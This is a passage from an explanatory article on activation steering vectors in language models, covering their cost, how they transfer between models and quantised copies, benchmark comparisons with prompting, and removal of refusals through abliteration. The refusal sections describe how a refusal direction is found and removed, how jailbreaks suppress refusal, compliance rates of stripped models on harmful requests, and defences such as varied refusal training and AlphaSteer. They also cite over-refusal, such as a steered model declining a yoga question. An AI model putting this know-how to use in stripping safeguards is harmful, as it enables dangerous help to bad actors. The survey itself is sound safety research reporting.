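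Applying a vector adds very little computation. Removing a projection from 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000 multiplications, against 16.8 million for one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. Software is a bigger obstacle than the computation. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steer2Edit* that fast programs for running models rely on a fixed sequence of calculations, which steering interrupts. Edited models and merged adapters avoid this problem. A prompt, unlike a vector, takes up part of the limited text that the model can consider at once. Goedecke wondered whether a vector could save that space by holding something long, such as knowledge of a programmer's whole codebase, but he expects that this would need fine-tuning.

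He also thinks prompting beats most simple uses of steering, because words allow much finer control than a slider. After hearing from readers, he accepts one exception, which is behaviour that training has fixed too firmly for a prompt to change.

Additions are simple to combine because they give the same total in any order. Projection removals can interfere with each other. If the directions for "ornate" and "gloomy" are not at right angles, the result depends on which is removed first.

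The table's last row applies to the person who starts the program. Someone chatting with a model on another person's server may see none of this, not even the prompt. The settings don't show what an edited model's maker changed, so even the person running it would have to compare its weights with the original's or notice the difference in its behaviour.

### Whether run-time steering does less damage

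In a May 2026 Hacker News discussion of Goedecke's post, a commenter argued for keeping vectors separate from models. Because stronger steering does more harm, it helps to be able to steer at run time only when needed and at the lowest strength that works, while an edited model carries the change all the time. Goedecke added a note to his post crediting the argument to antirez, the creator of DwarfStar 4. antirez gave no measurements with it, and in his own post about the project he says only that steering lets him use the model "with more freedom".

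A steered model and an edited model do the same calculation, apart from rounding, if both remove the same direction at the same strength, in the same places and on every token. Arditi and colleagues make this point about their own edit, and they use the run-time version's results for it. Any advantage of steering over editing therefore has to come from steering less strongly or less often.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell as they increased the strength of an "evil" vector. Xu and colleagues found that two models were best at producing coherent, relevant text when the strength was near zero, and got worse as it moved away from zero in either direction. The pattern was much the same for vectors, LoRA adapters and direct changes to the weights. So this loss of ability isn't specific to permanent edits, and the maker of an edited model can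 reduce it by choosing a lower strength before saving.

Steering sometimes does little damage to a model. *Centered Ablation* (2026), which studies projection removal at a model's last layer, reports MMLU scores within 0.7 points of those of the unsteered models. But MMLU is multiple choice, so it can miss damage to longer writing.

Finding the lowest safe strength is also difficult. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) added vectors to four models to steer seven behaviours. For each, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept the estimated loss on three ability tests within a set limit, then checked that choice on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With three points, 72.7 per cent did. Some settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three tests.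 A user who wants the smallest useful effect, rather than the largest acceptable one, should have less trouble. But that user will usually judge the strength from a few replies, where the only warnings are signs such as repetition or lost facts.

The maker of an edited model can test different strengths once for everyone who uses it. Glass and colleagues found that amplifying brevity at full strength in every layer produced broken text. They therefore searched for a separate strength for each layer that would shorten answers while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible.

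Sun and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against antirez's argument. Their method uses a steering vector to find the small components of a model that contribute to a behaviour, then permanently edits those components by different amounts. They compared it with three kinds of run-time steering at settings where the models did equally well on maths, coding and common-sense questions. The permanent edits beat the best of the three by 17.2 per cent on resisting attempts to bypass safety training, 9.8 per cent on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent on shortening the model's reasoning. So a precise permanent edit can do less damage than a blunt vector. But the run-time methods were active throughout each reply, so the comparison doesn't test the part of antirez's argument that rests on switching steering off when it isn't needed.

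## Whether a shared vector works on someone else's model

Someone who downloads jukofyork's vector for ornate prose may have a different version of the model or a more heavily quantised copy, and will certainly type different prompts. Any of these differences can weaken the vector's effect. Even if the vector works as intended, it may change the writing less than asking the model for ornate prose would.

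### Why a vector belongs to one model

Training starts from random numbers, and nothing in it fixes which part of the hidden state will represent which trait. Suppose two models each have a hidden state of only two numbers. Model A represents ornateness in the second number, so its steering vector for ornateness is (0, 1). Model B represents ornateness in the first number and length in the second. Adding (0, 1) to model B's hidden state makes its answers longer but no more ornate.

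Two models can use different directions for the same information even if they always give the same answers. In most current models, someone could rotate the whole hidden state and adjust the weights to match without changing any output. Separately trained models do seem to have much in common despite such differences. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, but a copied vector file doesn't include that rotation.

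Two models having the same width doesn't make their steering vectors interchangeable. Two random unit vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a dot product of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, in magnitude. If the directions in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 are unrelated, a vector made for one and loaded into the other will typically put less than 2 per cent of its push in the intended direction. The rest will alter whatever the second model represents in other directions.

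### Quantised copies

Quantisation is a much easier case, because rounding the parameters doesn't change the layout of the hidden state. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) made vectors separately from full-precision, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the 8-bit vectors scored 0.989 to 0.998 against the full-precision ones, and the 4-bit vectors scored 0.945 to 0.990. Even at 0.945, a vector of length 1 pushes the hidden state 0.945 in the original direction and about 0.33 at right angles to it.

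Bhandari and Wade steered each copy with its own vector, whereas someone who downloads a file uses a vector made on another copy. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) tested that situation on two models of about 2 billion parameters, using vectors that reduce toxic language. On 4-bit copies, toxicity was not significantly higher with an ordinary mean-difference vector made at full precision than with one made on the 4-bit copy itself. The confidence intervals extended to an increase of at most 14 per cent.

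Neither study went below four bits or used the quantisation formats found in GGUF files, so their results don't cover the two-bit parameters in DwarfStar 4. Quantisation can also do more damage than steering. With no vector loaded, Bhandari and Wade's 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B solved 36.5 per cent of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test, against 54.5 per cent at full precision. A user who tried a vector only on the 4-bit copy could easily blame the vector for errors caused by quantisation.

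### Base models and fine-tunes

Vectors are less effective when moved between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swaps vectors among the base, instruction-tuned and maths versions of models in three families. The vectors came from training on maths, not from contrasting prompts. On the base models, vectors from the instruction-tuned versions gave 38%, 36% and 28% of the improvement from the base models' own vectors. Vectors from the maths versions gave 32% in one family and 74% in another.

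A vector made for an official instruction-tuned model may have some effect on a hobbyist's fine-tune of that model. But the recommended strength and the maker's test results no longer apply, so the user has to test the vector again.

### Translating a vector between models

To move a vector between unrelated models, researchers learn a translation. They run models A and B on the same ordinary text, record both sets of hidden states, and fit a matrix M and an offset b so that

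h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Adding a vector d to model A's hidden state h_A changes the mapped state from M h_A + b to M(h_A + d) + b. The offset b cancels, so the difference is M d. Rescaling M d to a suitable length gives the vector for model B. M doesn't have to be square, so the two models can have different widths.

Several groups have tried moving vectors between models of different sizes from the same family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved vectors that change the language of a reply between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common ones. Vectors that make a model follow formatting instructions did worse. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*,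 used the same pair of models and found that, on most of their multiple-choice tasks, a vector translated from the smaller model changed the larger model's answers much as a vector made for the larger model did.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) derives the translation from the vectors each model uses to score possible next tokens, rather than from hidden states. It steers the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with steering vectors from much smaller versions. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) extended translation based on hidden states to a 70-billion-parameter model, but had to choose a new layer and strength for each receiving model.

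Translating vectors between model families is harder, partly because the families divide text into different tokens. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors translated from Gemma to Llama scored 5.6 points lower than Llama's own on a measure of how faithfully the output followed the concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, translated sentiment and truthfulness vectors in every direction between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared vectors at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally, so that a translated vector couldn't do well just by being applied more strongly. The translated vectors had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. Part of the loss may come from the translation itself, which fitted the test material less well than ordinary text.

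Translating a vector between models is useful for research, but it does little for someone with a downloaded file. Sadeghi and Becker's translation needed 12,800 texts and access to both models. Anyone who has the maker's prompts and can run the second model can usually make a new vector faster, and the new vector will fit that model. Publishing the prompts and code, as jukofyork does, is therefore more helpful than publishing a translation.

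### Different prompts

A vector can also fail on the model it was made for. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first work to examine how the effect varies from one prompt to the next. Some concepts barely responded to steering, and some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. An average can hide these failures. For example, a vector that raises a trait by 2 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the other 30 still has an average effect of +1.1 points.

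Much of the trouble came from the multiple-choice format, because a vector could push the model towards a particular answer token or position instead of the behaviour. Simple changes to the data did not fix this. Vectors also generalised less well when they pushed a model towards something it doesn't normally do, which is often what people want a vector for.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines two geometric warning signs that a vector may be unreliable. One is disagreement among the differences that the maker averages to produce the vector. For example, differences of (4, 0) and (0, 4) average to (2, 2), which points 45 degrees away from both. The other is poor separation, where positive and negative examples overlap along the finished vector. The maker can check for both before publishing the vector.

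Whether a steering vector works may depend more on the user's prompts than on the prompts its maker used. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests vectors meant to make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a cue planted in the question. On Gemma-3 12B, the effect depended mainly on the setting in which the vector was used, and less on the one it came from. On Qwen-3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on the GPQA questions, where vectors made from any of the datasets worked. A good result on the maker's prompts is therefore weak evidence that the vector will work on someone else's.

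The maker's choices still matter a great deal, especially the source of the hidden states. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method the same and changed only the text and tokens they took the hidden states from. Their tasks included mentioning ordinary things such as cats or coffee, adopting a style, refusing and talking nonsense. They counted a reply as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable.

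| Text used | Hidden state taken from | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | Mean of all tokens | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | Mean of all tokens | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
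| Answer only | Mean of all tokens | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Averaging over finished answers gave the worst results, even though those answers show the behaviour most clearly. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal appears when the model is about to produce the behaviour. Vogel's recipe already takes the hidden state at that point. Ye and colleagues improved on it by subtracting the hidden state for a matching text without the request, which removes what the two texts share. jukofyork's baseline prompts have much the same effect. Ye and colleagues report the best scores from a search over many layers and strengths, so a hobbyist who tries only a few settings will probably get lower scores.

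Another remedy is to adapt the steering to each prompt. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first checks whether a prompt needs steering, then builds a vector for it. The paper reports better results on safety and truthfulness with little loss of general usefulness. llama.cpp's control-vector files can't store such a system because they hold only fixed vectors.

It is less clear whether this flexibility is necessary. Makarov replaced the single vector with a mixture that varied from token to token. At high strength, the mixture left 37 to 61 per cent less toxicity than the mean-difference vector did. But a version that added the same vector to nearly every token also left 14 to 30 per cent less, so a better fixed vector might provide some of the gain.

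### Vectors against prompts and fine-tuning

*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), is the best-known comparison of steering with its alternatives. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The model answers ordinary instructions while each method is used to bring a concept into its answers. Another language model then scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which are presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

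The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero, so a vector gets no credit for making the model mention the bridge in gibberish. For each model, the table shows the score at the earlier of the two layers, averaged over all four tests.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
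| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| Small trained function on the hidden state (LoReFT) | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.105 |

Prompting scored much higher than the other methods on the larger model. The mean difference scored about a quarter as much on average, and a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many candidate directions, scored even lower.

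The low scores for PCA and the mean difference don't directly apply to hobbyists' files. *AxBench* ran PCA on the positive examples alone, whereas Vogel's library uses differences between pairs. *AxBench*'s mean-difference vectors came from whole texts, with positive and negative examples that answered different instructions. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that taking activations at the last token of prompts asking for the concept would have worked better. The sparse autoencoder's score also depended on the choice of direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose directions and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark.

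A newer comparison suggests that the main weakness is in how people usually make vectors. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares a trained "shift adapter", which is one fixed vector per layer, with the best of six vectors calculated without training, across 18 models and nine behaviours. The trained vectors scored 0.68 overall and the calculated ones 0.17. For bullet points the two were almost equal, at 0.89 and 0.88. For writing in French, talking like a pirate or playing a grumpy critic, the calculated vectors did no better than the unsteered model, while the trained ones scored from 0.19 to 0.43.

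Programs can also load trained vectors, so a control-vector file can have a fairly strong effect. But hobbyists mostly calculate the vectors in their collections from prompts, and people who use those should first try asking the model for what they want.

### How much strength costs

Bhandari and Wade measured how strongly a model can be steered before its replies fail, using vectors that make its reasoning longer or shorter. A reply failed if it ran on, repeated itself or stopped immediately. All the vectors had length one, and the table lists the strengths at which few or no replies failed.

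| Model | Average size of hidden state | Usable strengths | Most shortening before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | About 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | About 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | −40 to 40 | About 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | −200 to 200 | About 12% |

A strength of 40 is safe for Qwen but ten times too high for Mistral. Dividing the strength by the size of the hidden state narrows the gap, but the upper limits still differ nearly sixfold, at 0.15 for Qwen, 0.38 for Mistral, 0.50 for Gemma and 0.85 for Llama.

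As the strength rose from 0 to 40, Qwen's typical reply grew smoothly from 203 tokens to 258. Above 40, the model suddenly broke down, and replies began to run towards the 2,048-token limit. In the other direction, replies became slightly shorter, and then the model stopped before writing anything. Quantisation hardly changed the strengths at which these failures occurred.

Moderate steering reduced performance much less. For vectors that changed sentiment, Bhandari and Wade mostly chose the strength that gave half the largest effect, and the full-precision models lost 2 to 5 percentage points on GSM8K. In *AxBench*, relevance to the instruction fell steadily as strength rose. At the earlier layers, the concept also began to fade once the strength was too high.

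Some common tests miss the damage from steering. When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token, MMLU scores stayed flat at every strength, because the vector is applied only once for a multiple-choice answer. When they steered all tokens, as llama.cpp does, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.36.

Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, has a different weakness. It can fall when the text breaks down, because repetition is easy to predict. Makarov found that the ordinary vector at strength 3 removed 76 to 85 per cent of toxicity but raised perplexity on harmless prompts by 23 to 37 per cent. One badly tuned variant had lower perplexity at strength 3 than at strength 2, although its text had collapsed into fragments.

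### What a publisher would have to state

For a stranger to reproduce a vector's effect, its publisher would have to provide the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact version, its quantisation and a digest of the model file |
| Layers | Which layers the vector changes, and whether the program counts from 0 or 1 |
| Operation | Addition or projection removal, where in the layer it happens, which tokens it affects, and any companion file such as a debias vector |
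| Strength | The recommended range and sign, the size of the hidden state, and the point where replies start to fail |
| Test results | Scores for the unsteered, steered and prompted model on new prompts, the share of prompts on which the vector backfired, and the loss on a test that requires written answers |

The final test should use different prompts from those used to choose the strength. Wu and colleagues split their instructions in half for this reason. The test also has to measure what the model writes. Sadeghi and Becker's best directions for detecting truthfulness detected it very well, but they changed the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the mean difference did. Unwanted effects on safety need separate tests.

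Existing collections supply only parts of this. They could easily add one short prompt and the exact replies the model gives with and without the vector when the software always picks the most probable token. Small numerical differences between machines could change a word or two, but if the reply with the vector loaded matches the reply without it, the user can tell that the program hasn't applied the vector.

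## Using vectors to remove refusals

Steering can change whether a model answers a request as well as how it writes. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models originally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but far fewer once the direction was removed. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

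A model can stop refusing without giving any real help, for instance by writing nonsense. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored each reply to the harmful requests twice, by searching it for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by having a separate model judge whether the content was harmful. They also edited the weights of several models and tested them on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table shows the compliance rate, the percentage of requests that each model carried out. A system prompt is text that whoever runs a model places before the conversation.

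| Model | Unedited | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The edited models still refused most requests when used with Llama 2's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. This offers little protection on a local model, where the user chooses the system prompt. The wording of the prompts doesn't seem to fully explain the gap between the two model families, which may also differ in how closely they follow any system prompt.

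Arditi and colleagues present their work mainly as proof that such a direction exists. They named the direction after its effect and don't know what it represents. It could represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### One direction or several

Later work has found more structure in refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, each forming a cone. Adding a cone's basic directions together in any positive amounts gives another direction in the same family. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) were the basic directions, (3, 1) would control refusal too. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for whether a request is harmful from a direction for whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks, prompts written to get round safety training, suppressed the refusal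 while the model still represented the request as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models. They included refusals over safety, refusals of tasks the model can't do or questions too vague to answer, and mistaken refusals of harmless questions. Each kind had its own direction. In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost at right angles.

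At a similarity of 0.5, removing one direction takes away only a small part of another:

√(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87

So 87 per cent of the second direction's length remains, and we might expect some refusals to survive. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the four categories that concerned missing abilities or unclear questions. However, Joad and colleagues also found a single direction whose removal suppressed refusals of every kind, so having several refusal directions does not necessarily make a model's refusals hard to remove.

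Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the strength rose, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals, which might cite a policy, ask for missing information or change the subject.

Different refusal vectors can have the same effect, probably because later layers process them in the same way. In *What Drives Representation Steering*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared refusal vectors made by three methods in two small models. The vectors had similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they acted through largely the same connections inside the model, with an overlap of around 90 per cent or more.

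### How people share refusal removal

Most people who share a way to remove refusals publish whole abliterated models. A small vector can make the same kind of change. Cheng and colleagues set 85 to 96 per cent of the numbers in such vectors to zero and kept most of the effect. The published counts cover whole models, so they don't measure how many people share vectors for this purpose.

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR. The story also cites a finding by NCITE, a counter-terrorism consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, that abliterated models now outnumber models stripped of safeguards in other ways, such as fine-tuning.

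*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), in the journal *Future Internet*, covers all of these methods. It draws on a search of Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words associated with removing safeguards. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. Most held one model, and more than half offered files in GGUF format. Together, the repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads, compared with 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

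The top five accounts served 60.6 per cent of the downloads that the study could track, and the top 20 served 85.8 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the 60.6 per cent figure for the top 5 per cent of providers instead of the top five, but that must be a slip. Five per cent of 1,303 accounts is about 65, which would include the top 20 and so must have served at least 85.8 per cent.

The total of 8,608 is approximate because the search relied on keywords. Two of them, "roleplay" and "unlock", could easily match models that still refuse harmful requests, and the search would miss a modified model with an ordinary name and description. Download counts are also uncertain, since one person may download the same model several times and Hugging Face gave no download figures for 837 of the models. The difference between the two surveys doesn't show a trend, because NPR's figure covers only abliterated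 models.

### How often modified models comply

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 per cent of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. GPT-5 graded the replies, and its decisions about compliance matched the author's 99.7 per cent of the time on a sample of 300.

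Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as help with fraud, rose from almost none to more than 75 per cent, one of the largest changes. Compliance with requests for biased content changed least. Larger models didn't consistently comply more often than smaller ones, so the effect isn't limited to models that need expensive hardware.

The gap of about 61 percentage points does not measure what abliteration does to a given model. The 20 modified models included fine-tuned and merged ones, and most had no counterpart among the five unmodified models. The author also chose the modified models by a rule that favoured large, recent models from each family. With only five unmodified models, one can shift the average considerably. One of them, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, complied with 39 per cent of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent.

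A 2026 pilot of a counter-terrorism benchmark produced similar results. It covered nearly 2,500 graded replies from 27 models, including two whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Those two complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57 per cent of replies were full refusals, and in another 15 per cent the model objected but answered anyway. Compliance with requests for the same technical content ranged from 17 to 42 per cent, depending on the reason the user gave.

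Each request in the pilot was a single question, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model, so a persistent user would probably get models with intact safeguards to comply more often. Two models with safeguards removed are too few to generalize from. But both the pilot and the larger study found that removing safeguards greatly increases compliance, and that models with safeguards don't always refuse.

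### Willingness and knowledge

Removing refusals makes a model answer more requests but doesn't add to its knowledge. If a small model is poor at chemistry, its abliterated version is no better, and may give a confident but invented answer where the original would have refused. A compliance rate counts convincing mistakes along with correct answers, so a model that complies with every request may still be of little use to someone planning harm. The risk grows with the model's knowledge and skill, which the developer determined in training.

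Removing refusals can also make a model slightly worse at other tasks. Arditi and colleagues compared edited models with the originals on several standard tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids popular misconceptions. The table shows the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
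| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Most changes on the first two tests are small enough to be due to chance, but TruthfulQA scores fell for every model. The edit may affect this test because many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. Alternatively, the edit may make a model more agreeable and so more inclined to give the popular answer. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

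The loss can be larger in the models that people download. A later test compared a popular abliterated model of 27 billion parameters with its original. The abliterated model scored only slightly lower on MMLU, at 83.8 per cent compared with 84.4. On TruthfulQA, the score fell from 40.3 to 34.5 per cent when the model had to pick the one true answer, and from 58.3 to 51.4 per cent on a version that measures how much probability the model gives to all the true answers. The model's maker describes the method as crude, so a more careful edit might have done less damage.

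Modified models' written replies can have other faults. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2.6 per cent of the modified models' replies were nonsense, such as repeated sentences or meaningless symbols, and another 0.6 per cent were errors. The unmodified models produced no errors.

### Legitimate uses and misuse

Many users want to remove refusals because models turn down reasonable requests. In the Hacker News discussion of Goedecke's post, one commenter recalled early chatbots that wouldn't explain how to kill a process, which means to stop a program. Another posted a reply in which a local copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash declined to discuss a "historical or political" subject. Steering can reduce such refusals. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals of harmless requests fell almost to zero, but this also removed the refusals of harmful ones.

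Security researchers may instead want refusals removed so that a model will examine an attack they need to defend against, or to see how a system behaves once someone has defeated its safeguards. The second use is part of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses. In WYSU's NPR story, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, lists cybersecurity research and catching criminals among the legitimate uses. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, says police might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

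In the same story, the developer of a popular tool for removing refusals compares AI models to search engines and objects that a few companies decide which questions people may ask. He argues that if only powerful organisations had unrestricted models, they would entrench their power. His argument is strongest for political and historical questions and weaker for requests such as weapon instructions, where an answer could endanger other people.

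There is also evidence of misuse, mostly anecdotal. The NPR story describes several X accounts whose owners said they had made pornography with abliterated models. It also reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended a refusal-removal tool to someone who wanted help with scam calls. The story doesn't connect any of this to a completed attack or fraud. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites research showing, in a more controlled setting, that an uncensored model could help to develop ransomware.

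Hunter worries more about abliterated models encouraging people than about the information they provide. He describes models that respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful praise, and fears the effect on someone who has no other social contact. A test that only records whether the model complied would miss the encouraging tone.

These accounts can't establish how common either kind of use is, because both leave little trace on a local model. People who boast publicly about misuse may also differ from those who keep quiet about it.

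### Making refusals harder to remove

Developers might be able to make refusal less dependent on one direction by changing how they train models to refuse. Labunets studied this in OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a small open-weight model (*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, 2026). Developers often train models on refusals that begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Each example then pushes the hidden state in a similar way, which concentrates refusal in a few directions and makes it easier to remove.

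Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank. To calculate it, we square the strength of a set of changes along each of several perpendicular directions, add the squares, and divide by the largest one. Strengths of 4 and 0 give a stable rank of 16/16 = 1, and strengths of 4 and 4 give 32/16 = 2. A higher stable rank means the changes are less concentrated in any one direction.

For the first tokens of the training refusals, the formula becomes very simple:

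stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

If all the refusals begin the same way, the stable rank is 1. If they are split equally among five openings, it is 5. If half begin the same way, it is 2, no matter how varied the other half is. Adding a few unusual refusals to a large set of "I'm sorry" examples therefore hardly changes the stable rank.

This formula describes the training examples, whose variety the model might not preserve. Labunets therefore analysed the existing model and fine-tuned it on controlled sets of refusals. When the refusals had more varied openings, the stable rank inside the model was higher and removing a single direction was less effective.

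This result is promising because varied refusals would be easy to write. But it comes from one model with a billion parameters, and the attack removed only one direction. An attacker could try to remove more directions or fine-tune the refusals away. Developers also have to apply the method before release, since they can't retrain copies that people have already downloaded.

A second defence uses steering to strengthen refusals. Adding a refusal direction to every request would make a model turn down harmless ones as well, as in the yoga example. Earlier methods tried to refine the direction or to add it only when a request looked malicious. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, argue that these rely too much on hand-made rules, and instead train a matrix Δ that calculates a separate push for each hidden state h:

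h' = h + a Δh

Here a is the steering strength. Training makes Δh almost zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal direction for malicious ones. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the second is always 0 for harmless requests and 1 for malicious ones. Steering with a matrix that ignores the first number and turns the second into the refusal direction would leave (5, 0) unchanged but push (5, 1) towards refusal. The harmless hidden states lie in the null space of the matrix, the set of inputs that it turns into zero.

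Sheng and colleagues tested the method against several kinds of jailbreak. It produced refusals more reliably than the other steering methods they tried and largely preserved the models' general abilities, which the other methods reduced. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers could use it to block jailbreaks without retraining the model.

This steering can't stop the owner of a local model from removing refusals, because the owner can leave it off. A llama.cpp control-vector file also can't store Δ.

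Some developers may instead limit what a model knows. Early research described in the NPR story found that filtering material about biological weapons from training data can reduce how often a model gives harmful information. Removing refusals wouldn't restore knowledge the model never acquired. But filtering works only for subjects that developers can separate from useful science, and much of medicine and biology has both helpful and harmful uses.

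### A steering file kept private

antirez, whom Willison identifies as Salvatore Sanfilippo, had to decide whether to publish a refusal-removing vector of his own. In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter said that he had used DwarfStar 4's steering to remove refusals completely from its model, but had not released the file. The comment is almost certainly by antirez. Its writer refers to the example prompts that he supplies with DwarfStar 4, and Goedecke's note credits antirez with the comment's argument for steering at run time.

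antirez had already published the steering feature, its instructions and a harmless set of example prompts. He reasoned that people who could prepare suitable data and understand the instructions would be able to make their own vector. He was less sure about people who would only copy and paste a finished one. He thought it might be good for them to have a model without refusals too, but because he was in doubt he kept the file private, and he described himself as "highly perplexed" by the question.

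His decision makes it harder for people without technical skill to remove refusals, but people with some skill can still do it. The decision has less effect as the remaining work gets easier, which is already happening. Schwartz says that removing a model's safeguards used to require a senior data scientist, but now takes only an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400. People can also download thousands of abliterated models, although most are smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Flash and may be less capable.

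Because antirez withheld the file, security researchers who would use it responsibly don't have it, and other people can't test his claim that it removes refusals completely. He gave no measurements to support that claim. He can still publish the vector later, but he couldn't recall it once other people had copies.

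## Using vectors to install personas

Some shared vectors change a model's persona as well as its prose. A persona is a stable pattern of traits, tone and self-description. For example, a chatbot might flatter everyone, write breathlessly and claim to be the user's old friend. A writing style is narrower, because a model can switch from plain to ornate prose without treating the user differently or claiming to be someone else. A role set by a prompt is an instruction that the model may only partly follow. For example, a model told to be a lawyer will often give legal advice while still calling itself a language model.

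### Anthropic's persona vectors

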